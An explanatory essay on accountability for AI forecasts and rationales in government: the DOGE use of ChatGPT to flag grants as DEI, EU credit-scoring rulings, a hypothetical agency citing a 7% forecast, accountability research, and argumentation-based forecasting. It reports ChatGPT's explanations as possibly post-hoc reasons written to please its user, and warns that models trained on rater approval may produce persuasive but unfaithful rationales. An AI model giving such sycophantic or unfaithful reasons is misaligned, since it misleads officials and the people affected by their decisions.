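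President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff rated existing grants by their connection to DEI. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office set up to cut spending, then looked for more grants to cancel. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and then giving an explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither employee read the grant applications.

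ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" exhibition, and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It also answered "Yes" for discussions about Chinese American veterans, with the explanation that the project would recognize their contributions. It answered "No" for a program in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature, with the explanation that the project "focuses on veterans". The explanation for the Chinese American project reads like a description of the project when taken alone, but the comparison with the Texas program suggests that the veterans' ethnicity made the difference.

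Fox copied the explanations word for word into spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale" and sent lists of grants to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written them, but he could see that some made no sense. He told Fox that nothing justified cancelling a grant whose rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that the decision was Fox's. The two DOGE employees rejected his recommendation. The rationales let McDonald find errors and object, but his objection had no effect because he had lost control of a decision that was legally his.

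The grantees never received these rationales. They got form letters in McDonald's name, which said the agency was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. When the grantees sued, the government first produced a record of 27 documents that also left out ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered it to complete the record and allowed the grantees' lawyers to seek further evidence.

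McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because the government had targeted viewpoints it disliked and grants it associated with the previous administration. And they violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. Some grantees had also argued under the Administrative Procedure Act that the cancellations were arbitrary, but McMahon did not decide those claims. The ruling therefore does not establish when an AI's reasons are good enough to pass ordinary review of an agency's decision.

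The government argued that ChatGPT had classified the grants by viewpoint, not the government itself. McMahon compared this to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented citations in a brief. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. Fox also endorsed some of the reasoning under oath, agreeing that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans after the Civil War, counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

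ChatGPT's explanations could help the grantees even if they did not accurately report what had produced its answers. The prompt asked for the verdict first, so unless the model had reasoned beforehand, it came up with each explanation after answering. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons to please its user, though nobody tested this. The explanations were still evidence of the officials' reasons, and for the constitutional claims it mattered only that officials had used the classifications to cancel grants.

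*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher 2026) calls such direct evidence of motive extremely rare in constitutional cases. It may stay rare, because an official who wanted to hide a motive could give the model a neutral prompt, or ask it for an acceptable reason to cancel a grant already on the list. Someone challenging a forecast would also have less evidence if the official had used only the probability and ignored the text.

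McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government's appeal is before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which could still change the result or narrow the reasoning. *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, by the advocacy group Constitutional Accountability Center, describes the issue on appeal as whether the cancellations violated equal protection.

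### AI-drafted rules

Officials have proposed a much larger role for language models in making regulations. According to Ascher and Lewis, DOGE proposed in 2025 to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026 and to save 93% of the working hours. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. The Department of Transportation reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules in minutes or even seconds.

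Ascher and Lewis argue that the law probably requires a person to do more than approve the output. One of their reasons is that a language model may invent facts, ignore an important issue or misread a long record, which are much the same faults that made the airbag decision arbitrary. This objection weakens as models improve, and it would not apply to an AI-drafted rule without such errors.

Ascher and Lewis's other argument would apply even to a perfect draft. The law requires agencies to consider the evidence and the public's comments before they make a rule, and Ascher and Lewis think Congress expected officials to reason about the problem themselves. If an official signs a rule without that reasoning, its stated reasons may be good, but nobody in the agency has weighed them. They also point out that an official with strong opinions can change their mind, whereas a developer or a prompt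 could prevent a model from questioning its instructions.

Courts may find this second argument hard to apply. Judges rarely ask officials how they studied a record and have long let them rely on staff summaries. McMahon's ruling could even help an agency that uses AI. If a machine's bad reasons become the government's own when officials adopt them, the government could argue that good reasons do too. To win, a challenger might need evidence about the process, such as a log showing that the official had the draft open for only two minutes.

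Ascher and Lewis quote DOGE's former general counsel, who wrote that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI. They present their own standards as provisional and leave open how the law should treat more modest uses of AI.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher suggests that agencies treat a language model like a capable junior employee. It can review research, set out competing views, criticize a draft and summarize comments, but someone must check its work. He recommends giving reviewers the prompts as well as the output, since a leading prompt can produce the answer its author wanted. He also suggests asking the same question several times, because differences between the answers can reveal uncertainty that a single answer would hide.

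Ascher would not let agencies use a model if checking its answer takes as much work as doing the task without it. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court decision, but can't easily check it against every relevant decision. Summaries of thousands of comments are a difficult case, though an agency could test a model by comparing its summaries of comments on past rules with the ones staff wrote at the time.

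A forecast for 2040 is even harder to check, since an agency could verify the cited facts but not the outcome. Human experts' long-range forecasts have the same problem, so a strict version of Ascher's principle would rule out many forecasts that agencies already use.

An agency can spend years writing a defence of a single rule, so AI drafting has an obvious appeal. But some of the value of giving reasons comes from the work of writing them. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

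### When a probability counts as a decision

European judges have ruled on cases in which the disputed output was a probability. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. It gave her the score and a general description of the method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets.

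The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (case C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a probability of repayment is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

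The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The ruling therefore places the duty to explain on SCHUFA. An official who cites FutureSearch's 7% is like the bank, because the official usually doesn't know how that number was produced either.

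The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that the credit company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand them.

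The word "actually" brings this duty closer to requiring a faithful explanation than the ordinary American duty to give reasons does. A plausible account of why someone might be a bad risk does not meet the duty if the system relied on other factors. The court also suggested explaining to the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company could say that the score would have been high enough if the customer had lived at the same address for two more years.

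If the score comes from a fixed formula, the company can easily test such a statement by changing one entry and recalculating the score. For an AI forecaster, the company would need repeated runs with and without the change, as in the ultraviolet trial. The model's written prediction of what its output would have been is weaker evidence than those runs.

The court held that a company claiming the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's rights. This would be a sensible arrangement for forecasting companies too, because a regulator could examine their prompts and corrections without revealing them to competitors.

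These rights cover automated decisions about people, based on their personal data. They would apply to a forecast that a particular applicant will default, but not to one about the rate of colds. They also depend on how heavily someone relies on the output. A lender that treats the score as one factor among several may fall outside the *SCHUFA* rule, and the court did not say exactly how much reliance counts as "strongly".

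Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a person has the final say. If an organization uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, the affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine eligibility for public benefits. A system that forecasts colds is not clearly on that list.

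Article 86 also requires less explanation than *Dun & Bradstreet*. An organization could comply by saying that it gave a score considerable weight, without explaining how the system produced the score. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed the rules for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so people will probably have little use for it before then.

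### An agency that cites a 7% forecast

Suppose hospital workers petition a US workplace safety agency to require employers to clean the air in their buildings. The agency estimates that the rule would cost $1 billion and bring benefits worth $12 billion if it halved the rate of colds by 2040. It counts any smaller reduction as worth nothing. Citing FutureSearch's forecast and rationale, it puts the chance of success at 7% and the expected benefit at $840 million, and refuses the petition. (The petition and the dollar figures are invented.)

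The workers could sue, but they would start at a disadvantage because courts review an agency's refusal to make a rule even more leniently than a rule it has made. Courts still require a reason that fits the statute. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected the government's reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars because they did not meet that requirement. The table lists what the workers could demand.

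| Demand | How the rationale helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A connection between the forecast and the refusal | It shows that the question was about halving colds | It does not consider whether a smaller reduction would justify the rule |
| The evidence | It names sources, such as the ultraviolet trial, that a specialist can check | It does not show how much each source moved the number |
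| The method | It may mention that several agents contributed | It usually leaves out the prompts, the separate runs and any correction |
| Proof of reliability | It gives no direct help | The agency needs a record on comparable questions |
| A response to contrary evidence | It gives the workers specific claims to rebut | A new text written for the lawsuit normally comes too late |
| A new forecast without the ultraviolet trial | It suggests which source to remove | No established rule entitles the workers to one |

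The workers' best argument is that the forecast gives the chance that colds will halve, but a rule that reduced them by a fifth might still be worth far more than $1 billion. They can make this argument without knowing anything about the model. The error is similar to the one in the airbag case.

The refusal may also be circular. FutureSearch's system was asked how likely colds were to halve, not how likely they were to halve if the government required cleaner air. Its third reason mentions the cost of cleaning air, so the forecast may be based on the assumption that few employers would pay for it voluntarily. The agency would then be justifying its refusal to make a rule with a forecast that assumes there is no rule. The rationale helps here because the workers would see no hint of this problem in the 7% alone.

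The rationale helps least in judging the size of the probability. At these costs, the rule is worth making if the chance of success is above 8.3%. FutureSearch's 7% is below that threshold and Preseen's 8.8% is above it. The five invented runs have a median of 7% but a mean of 11.8%, so using the mean instead of the median could also reverse the decision. The four reasons would fit any of these figures equally well. To make this argument, the workers would need the separate runs and the formula, which the agency might not have if it bought only the finished forecast.

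A court might defer to the 7% figure as a prediction within the range that experts would accept, especially if the agency's own scientists had endorsed it. Or it might hold that the agency had not explained its model, because the agency could not say why it used this system, how the system reached 7%, or whether the system had ever been accurate over fourteen years. Existing law supports the second response if the workers raise these questions, but courts have usually applied the duty to explain models when agencies made rules rather than when they refused petitions.

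In *Prometheus*, the lack of contrary evidence from the public helped the agency. The workers should therefore submit Preseen's forecast, a better ultraviolet trial or their own runs of the system while the agency is still considering the petition. If they wait until the lawsuit, the court will probably refuse to consider the new evidence.

If the workers suspect that the agency decided to refuse and then looked for a low forecast, they could ask for its prompts and any earlier forecasts. An agency that ran the question ten times and published only the lowest answer would be in serious trouble if this came out. But the published rationale would not reveal the other nine answers, and courts rarely order a search for such records without strong evidence of bad faith.

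Even if the workers won, the court would probably tell the agency to reconsider rather than require it to make the rule. The agency could then commission a forecast that addressed the right question, publish the method and refuse again.

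## Judging forecasters by their results or by their reasoning

To prove to the hospital workers that FutureSearch's system is reliable, the agency would need a record of how the system's past forecasts turned out. Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, where people answer only for their results, from process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a judgment, regardless of how it turns out.

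### What a scored record can do

A Brier score measures how close forecast probabilities were to the outcomes, so a fluent rationale that persuades readers cannot improve it. Outsiders can calculate the score without seeing the model, its prompts or its activations. If a system mostly copies the market price and omits this from its rationale, its record will still show that it does no better than the market.

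Results can also justify steps that no argument about the question supports. None of the five invented runs on colds gave a reason for lowering 7% to 1.1%. The statistical correction is worth making only if it improves scores over many questions, and a track record can show whether it does. Tetlock and Mellers's chapter on US intelligence analysts, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, reports the similar argument that judging analysts by accuracy frees them to find methods that the official guidelines don't mention.

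Scoring works only if forecasters do best by stating what they believe. A rule that ensures this, as the Brier score does, is called strictly proper. Someone who believes that an event has probability q but states p should expect a Brier score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term depends only on the event, and the second is the expected penalty for stating a probability other than the one the forecaster believes. Someone who believes 14% and says 7% should expect a score worse by 0.07², or 0.0049.

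Some scoring rules look reasonable but are not proper. If the score were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, with lower scores being better, someone who believed an event had a 7% chance would expect a score of 0.13 for forecasting 7% and 0.07 for forecasting 0%. Forecasters would therefore have an incentive to exaggerate.

Even a proper scoring rule applies only to the questions the forecaster answers. Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers could raise their analysts' scores by adding easy questions or by reclassifying errors as "just off on timing". Companies have long had this problem with other targets. When division managers at Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose, they changed shipment dates and paid early for services to make earnings grow steadily.

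An AI company can also run many versions of its system and advertise the best one. If 20 versions have no skill and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming their results are independent. A record is therefore much more convincing if somebody else chose the questions and the company had to enter one system in advance, as in a public tournament.

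### How many questions it takes

Suppose a system gives 7% to many events that really happen 14% of the time. A customer wants a test that would wrongly fault an accurate forecaster only 5% of the time and would catch this one 80% of the time. In the usual approximation, the number of independent resolved questions required is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93) + 0.842 × √(0.14 × 0.86)) / (0.14 − 0.07)]² ≈ 104

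The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% and 80%. With 104 questions, about 7 events should happen if the forecasts are right, and about 15 if the true rate is 14%. Detecting smaller errors takes far more questions.

| How often events given 7% really happen | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 34 |
| 14% | 104 |
| 10% | about 500 |
| 8.8% | about 1,340 |

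A system that makes one such forecast a day, on questions that resolve quickly, would supply 104 in under four months. A human tournament that ran from 2014 to 2015 asked only 137 questions in ten months. A forecaster who gave about 7% on a tenth of them would need more than seven such seasons to reach 104. The last row of the table is discouraging for the hospital workers, since their case depended on whether the probability was 7% or 8.8%.

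These numbers are right only if the questions are independent, and often they are not, because one war or recession can decide many of them. If the questions came in groups of ten, and outcomes within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the customer would need about 290 questions instead of 104. An average score over all of a system's questions needs less data to show general skill, but it can hide this fault, which worsens the score on each affected question by only 0.0049.

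The forecast about colds answers a single question that resolves in 2040. FutureSearch could make 103 more fourteen-year forecasts today, but it could not test them until 2040, and by then it would probably have long since replaced the model that made them. It could instead test its current model on questions from 2012, but the model's training data probably includes what happened since.

### Where past accuracy may not carry over

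A customer might accept a record on short-term questions as a substitute. Tetlock and Mellers list seven common objections to scoring analysts' predictions, and several apply to this forecast, including the objection that deadlines are arbitrary. An expert who predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Union would last another five to ten years would have been wrong, but still much closer than most colleagues. If colds halve in 2041, after the deadline, the 7% forecast will get the same excellent score as if they had never declined.

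A forecast can also help bring about its own outcome. If the health official refuses Intercept's grant because of the 7%, success becomes less likely and the forecast will probably look better than it was.

Conditional forecasts are harder still to score, because nobody can observe the effects of a policy that was never adopted. A forecast whose condition has a 10% chance of coming true can be scored about one time in ten, so a company would have to make about 1,040 such forecasts to get 104 results. Officials need conditional forecasts more than other kinds, because they want to know what will happen if they act.

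Even scored conditional forecasts may not give them this. Alexander points out that an economy might do badly after one party wins because it was already doing badly and voters wanted a change. "If this party wins, the economy will probably be weak" could then be an accurate forecast whether or not the party's policies would hurt the economy.

To test whether AI systems confuse prediction with causation, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times to see what the change causes, which nobody can do with a real election. This will give early evidence, though success in a game with fixed rules would be weak support for a forecast about vaccines. Experts whom Alexander interviewed think AI systems are still worse than the best human forecasters at conditional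 questions, but expect them to improve gradually.

A good track record may also fail to predict accuracy on unusual questions. Forecasters who had done well on elections and economic data underestimated progress in AI.

### The case for reasons

FutureSearch has argued since 2024 that the facts, reasons and models behind a forecast are often more useful than the final number. The company sells forecasts with rationales, so it has an interest in this view, but the argument deserves attention.

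A forecasting tournament needs dozens of questions to identify the best forecasters, so contestants do best by making quick, sensible estimates and avoiding big mistakes. They get no credit for explaining their reasoning. Someone who spends half a day predicting how the Supreme Court will rule in one case may learn a lot about the justices, but the public sees only a percentage.

FutureSearch uses "model" to mean a small calculation that the reader can change. In an invented example, a forecaster puts the chance that a product against colds works at 40%, the chance that it reaches the market in time at 50%, and the chance that enough people use it at 35%. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so multiplying them gives 7%. A specialist who thinks the last chance should be twice as high can replace 35% with 70% and get 14%. The specialist can then see exactly where the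 two of them disagree without waiting until 2040 for the outcome.

Reasons also help people combine forecasts. Suppose two analysts each give a 70% chance that a wanted man is in a certain building, and each would have said 50% without any evidence. If they relied on independent evidence, the combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3, which is a probability of 84%. If both relied on the same informant, the combined probability is still 70%. Only their reasons show which case applies. Bridgewater's correction, which multiplies the log-odds by √3, would turn 70% into 81% in both cases.

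Sceptics reply that rationales take effort to produce and are often unnecessary. Most people use weather forecasts without knowing how meteorologists made them, because the forecasts have been accurate enough. Readers can also see from the numbers alone that opinion has shifted, or that two forecasters disagree and ought to talk. Some of the demand for rationales may come from distrust of forecasts in general. If so, an AI's rationale may not satisfy anyone, since people who suspect it of making up the number can suspect it of making up the reasons too.

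The point about effort has less force for AI than for people, because a model can easily write another page. Checking that page still takes a lot of work, such as opening all 212 sources on colds. The point about distrust is harder to answer. Distrust is a good motive for requesting reasons that the reader can test, but reasons the reader can't test may only make the forecast more acceptable, as the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment did for wrong answers.

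FutureSearch's argument is also mostly about learning, which does not require a faithful rationale. The specialist can learn from the three-part calculation even if the system produced the 7% first and then chose the parts to fit. But someone who wants to hold the company to account needs to know whether the 7% came from the calculation.

### What being questioned does to people

Supporters of process accountability expect it to provide information and also to make people think harder before making judgments they must explain. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when accountability reduces errors of judgment, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse.

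Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) showed in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* that the effects of accountability depend heavily on the audience and on when people commit to a position. They asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously, while the others expected to justify their opinions to another participant. Some of those knew that this participant was liberal, some knew that the participant was conservative, and the rest did not know the participant's politics. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half did so afterward.

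Coders scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A text that presented only one side scored 1, and one that presented two sides without connecting them scored 3.

| Whom participants expected to face | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
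| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to be questioned considered more sides of the issue if they had not yet taken a position and did not know what the questioner wanted to hear. Once they had taken a position, expecting questions made their thinking simpler, and they mostly looked for reasons why they were right. Those who knew the questioner's politics before taking a position tended to adopt views closer to the questioner's.

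The differences are small on a seven-point scale, and complex thoughts are not necessarily accurate. Opinions about the death penalty can't be scored against an outcome. But the timing of a rationale matters, because many people write theirs after settling on a number, and Tetlock and colleagues found that accountability hardened opinions people had already settled on.

In an interview with Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock says that for accountability to help, people must expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and they must not feel pressed to defend what they have already said or done. Quoting the 1999 review, Beck adds that people who consider an audience illegitimate may assert their views more strongly or stop trying. Tetlock concludes that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial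 effects on judgment and choice".

A later review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, is more positive. It covers 266 experiments and finds that accountability has many desirable effects on individual decisions, though it cautions that laboratory results do not always apply to government. But in *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and being accountable sometimes led these professionals to emphasize the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate.

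Most laboratory studies favour judging people by their process rather than their outcomes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that people who had to explain their methods gave better calibrated probabilities and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project. But participants in these studies usually did not know which methods their evaluators approved of, whereas employees generally do and can protect themselves by following the approved method even when it works badly. Patil and colleagues therefore doubt that the laboratory benefits would carry over to a real organization.

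### A tournament that compared the two

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this on real forecasts. They randomly assigned 1,850 people in the 2014–2015 season of the US intelligence tournament to be judged on outcomes, on process or on both equally. Participants forecast questions such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory and whether Ebola would reach the European Union. Everyone first took the same 90-minute course in good forecasting practice.

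Forecasters in the outcome group received Brier scores. Those in the process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of the score was based on activity that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often, including links in rationales and clicking on news stories. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful the rationales were and how well they applied what the course taught.

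Chang and colleagues measured accuracy by averaging the forecasts within each group and scoring the averages with the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. They also recorded how often people changed their own forecasts after reading a rationale.

| Judged on | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
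| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Being judged on reasoning made the process group significantly less accurate than the other two groups. It also made their rationales more persuasive than those of the outcome group, which was judged on accuracy. But readers who changed their forecasts gained no more accuracy from the process group's rationales than from the outcome group's. Overall, 85% of readers' changes were improvements.

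The outcome group's lead over the process group grew over the season. Chang and colleagues also scored the forecasts by plain distance from the outcome, and on that measure the outcome group's lead over both other groups grew. That measure favours extreme forecasts, so the Brier scores are better evidence. On Brier scores, the lead over the process group grew less, and the lead over the group judged on both did not grow from early questions to late ones. For individual forecasters, the differences between the groups were slight, and those judged on both did about as well as those judged on outcomes.

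In a separate comparison, forecasters judged on outcomes scored 0.282, much better than the 0.411 of a group that was not held accountable at all. Chang and colleagues concede that these groups were not well matched. The second group received no training, which probably mattered little, because untrained forecasters judged on outcomes did just as well as trained ones. But it also received no feedback, so the gap may reflect the value of learning one's results rather than the effect of having to answer for them.

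The process group's poor result may be due more to how the researchers measured good reasoning than to reasoning itself. Half of the process score depended on ratings, and Karvetski and colleagues found that the ratings from this same season were poor guides to the accuracy of single forecasts.

The activity half had a different weakness. Updating often and citing sources had predicted accuracy when forecasters earned no points for doing so. Once these activities were rewarded, forecasters could do them without trying to be accurate. Chang and colleagues did not tell forecasters exactly what was counted, which should have limited the problem. They acknowledge that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have closed the gap.

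The tournament was also ideal for learning from results, with more than 130 questions and an answer every week or two. Chang and colleagues leave open whether outcome accountability would do as well with fewer chances to learn, and they think their findings apply most to forecasts one or two years ahead. For the colds forecast, there will be no results to learn from for fourteen years.

### Whether this can work on a model

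In the 1989 experiment, people who expected to be questioned were more nervous and embarrassed than the others. A prompt that mentions a critic may not make a language model think harder out of fear of looking foolish. A developer could test whether the mention helps by telling a model that an expert with unknown views will examine its reasons, then comparing its Brier scores with and without the warning. Large gains seem unlikely, since Schoenegger and colleagues found no prompt that reliably improved forecasts.

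Training is a more promising substitute for fear, because it can change a model's behaviour without the model feeling anything. AlphaBet's training on its own Brier scores resembles outcome accountability without the social part. But this kind of training needs many results, and one bad forecast about colds would hardly change a model, even if the developer still had that model in 2040. It also doesn't meet Bovens's definition of accountability, since the model never has to explain anything to anyone.

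A developer could also penalize a model for poor reasons, which would be closer to process accountability. If people in the tournament who earned points for well-rated rationales became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, the same effect could be much stronger in a model trained on thousands of such ratings. The model might learn to write at length, cite sources and sound balanced, because raters like these things. The penalty would have to depend on whether the reasons affected the probability, which a rater who sees only the text cannot judge.

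The company behind the model can lose customers, so a public record gives it a strong reason to care about accuracy. But the record can go out of date. A human forecaster with ten good years is still the same person, while a company may replace its model every few months, and customers then have to decide how much to rely on the old scores when judging the new model.

Questioning the company about its reasoning runs into the problems that Tetlock describes. If the company knows that a department wants a low number, it may lean toward one, perhaps without intending to. Once it has published 7%, it will probably answer critics defensively. Customers would do better to hide which answer they prefer and to tell the company before it makes the forecast that independent experts will examine how it did so.

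An official who relies on the forecast works under conditions closer to Tetlock's. An agency knows before it decides that a court may examine its reasons, and it usually can't choose the judges. The rule against late reasons also fits this evidence, because an agency that explains itself only after a lawsuit begins is already committed to its decision. Expecting a lawsuit doesn't guarantee good thinking. But an official who refuses Intercept's grant in 2026 will probably have left the job by 2040, so anyone who wants to hold that official accountable has to ask about the reasoning now.

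## Ways to tie a forecast to its stated reasons and check the tie

Questioning an official about the reasons for a 7% forecast achieves little if those reasons did not produce the 7%. A developer can guarantee a connection by calculating the probability from the stated arguments. If the developer has not done this, outsiders can test for a connection by asking the system related questions and rerunning it on altered evidence.

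### Calculating the number from the arguments

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had language models write arguments for and against a claim, but used a fixed formula to reach the verdict. The model sometimes also writes arguments for and against those arguments. It then gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1. The formula combines these strengths with a starting value for the claim, which can be neutral (0.5) or the model's own estimate.

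The formula, called DF-QuAD, begins by combining the arguments on each side. If one side has n arguments with strengths v₁ to vₙ, their combined strength is

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

A side with no arguments has a strength of 0. If b is the starting value, S the combined support and A the combined attack, then

result = b − b × (A − S), if A is at least as large as S

result = b + (1 − b) × (S − A), if S is larger

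Suppose, using invented values, that a system starts the colds question at 0.10. It writes one supporting argument, that Intercept has money and a plan, with a strength of 0.3. It also writes two attacking arguments, that fifty years of vaccine work have failed (0.4) and that the ultraviolet trial found no significant benefit (0.5). The combined attack is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which exceeds the support by 0.4. The final forecast is 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.06.

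A specialist who thinks the trial was too small to prove much could cut its strength to 0.1. The combined attack would fall to 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46, and the result would rise to 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.084. That change would matter to the hospital workers, because the clean-air rule they want is worth making if its chance of success is above 8.3%.

The specialist could also keep the 0.5 and add a counterargument with a strength of 0.8, for example that the trial had too few participants. The formula then reduces the trial's strength to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1, and the forecast is again 8.4%. This way the record includes the reason for the change.

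Freedman and colleagues prove that such changes never move the result in the wrong direction. For instance, weakening an argument against the claim cannot lower the forecast, but it may leave the forecast unchanged. If the argument about vaccines had a strength of 1, the combined attack would be 1 however strong or weak the argument about the ultraviolet trial was. Another formula they discuss avoids this problem.

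The specialist's correction affects only the forecast about colds. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents a system, ArgEval, in which corrections carry over to later cases. ArgEval reads policy documents in advance and builds a general set of arguments for each possible decision, with the conditions under which each applies. For a particular case, it keeps the arguments whose conditions hold and combines them with DF-QuAD.

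ArgEval was tested on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. One argument against a treatment applied only if the tumour involved critical areas of the brain or the patient scored below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. If a doctor changes that argument's strength, the change affects every later patient who meets either condition. ArgEval performed about as well as a reasoning model while using a fraction of the computation, and in one case study, correcting a single case substantially improved its performance.

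A forecasting company could use the same design for a general argument, such as that companies tend to miss their own timetables. The company would then have to give that argument the same strength in every medical forecast or explain the exception. But a mistaken correction would spread as widely as a correct one. Success with clinical guidelines is also weak evidence that the design would work for forecasts, which are seldom based on agreed rules.

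### How accurate the calculated answers are

Freedman and colleagues tested their method on true-or-false claims, half of them true. On claims from medical exams, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly. It was right 74% of the time when the formula started from a neutral value, so that only the model's arguments determined the answer. Accuracy rose to 83% when the formula started from the model's own estimate, but asking the model for its confidence gave 82%. For GPT-3.5, starting from the model's estimate and asking for its confidence were equally accurate, to the nearest percentage point, on all three sets of claims. This suggests that the arguments rarely changed the verdict and that most of the accuracy came from the starting value, which nothing in the text explains.

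Some evidence also comes from forecasting. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) applies the method to 2,923 claims from Good Judgment's public forecasting site. *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (2025), by the same researchers, reports how well ordinary prompts did on these claims. The table compares accuracy without news articles, using one argument on each side.

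| Model | Ordinary prompt | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's own start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75% | 67% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 78% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 74% | 69% |

Calculating the answer from arguments made two models less accurate. The other two were more accurate when the calculation started from a neutral value, and equally accurate when it started from their own. The claims came from only 595 questions, many of them multiple-choice. If each question had at most one right answer, at least 80% of the claims were false, and rejecting every claim would have been more accurate than any result in the table.

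News articles helped more on a second set of 388 questions from Metaculus, where they raised one model's accuracy from 68% to 81%. All these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so a leading model might write and weigh arguments much better.

Accuracy is also a crude measure of a forecast because it records only whether the probability was on the right side of 50%. On the colds question, 6%, 8.4% and 30% would all score the same. The tests are therefore weak evidence of whether the calculated probabilities are good enough for a decision with a threshold of 8.3%.

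### What the formula does not explain

Only the last step of these systems, calculating the forecast from the argument strengths, is faithful by construction, though the systems as a whole are often described that way. Anyone can recalculate the 6% and see how much each argument contributed. But the model chose the strengths, and a reader cannot see why it gave the ultraviolet trial 0.5 and not 0.1. If the prompt included a low market price, the model might have given the attacking arguments higher strengths because of it, and the formula would faithfully turn those strengths into a low forecast.

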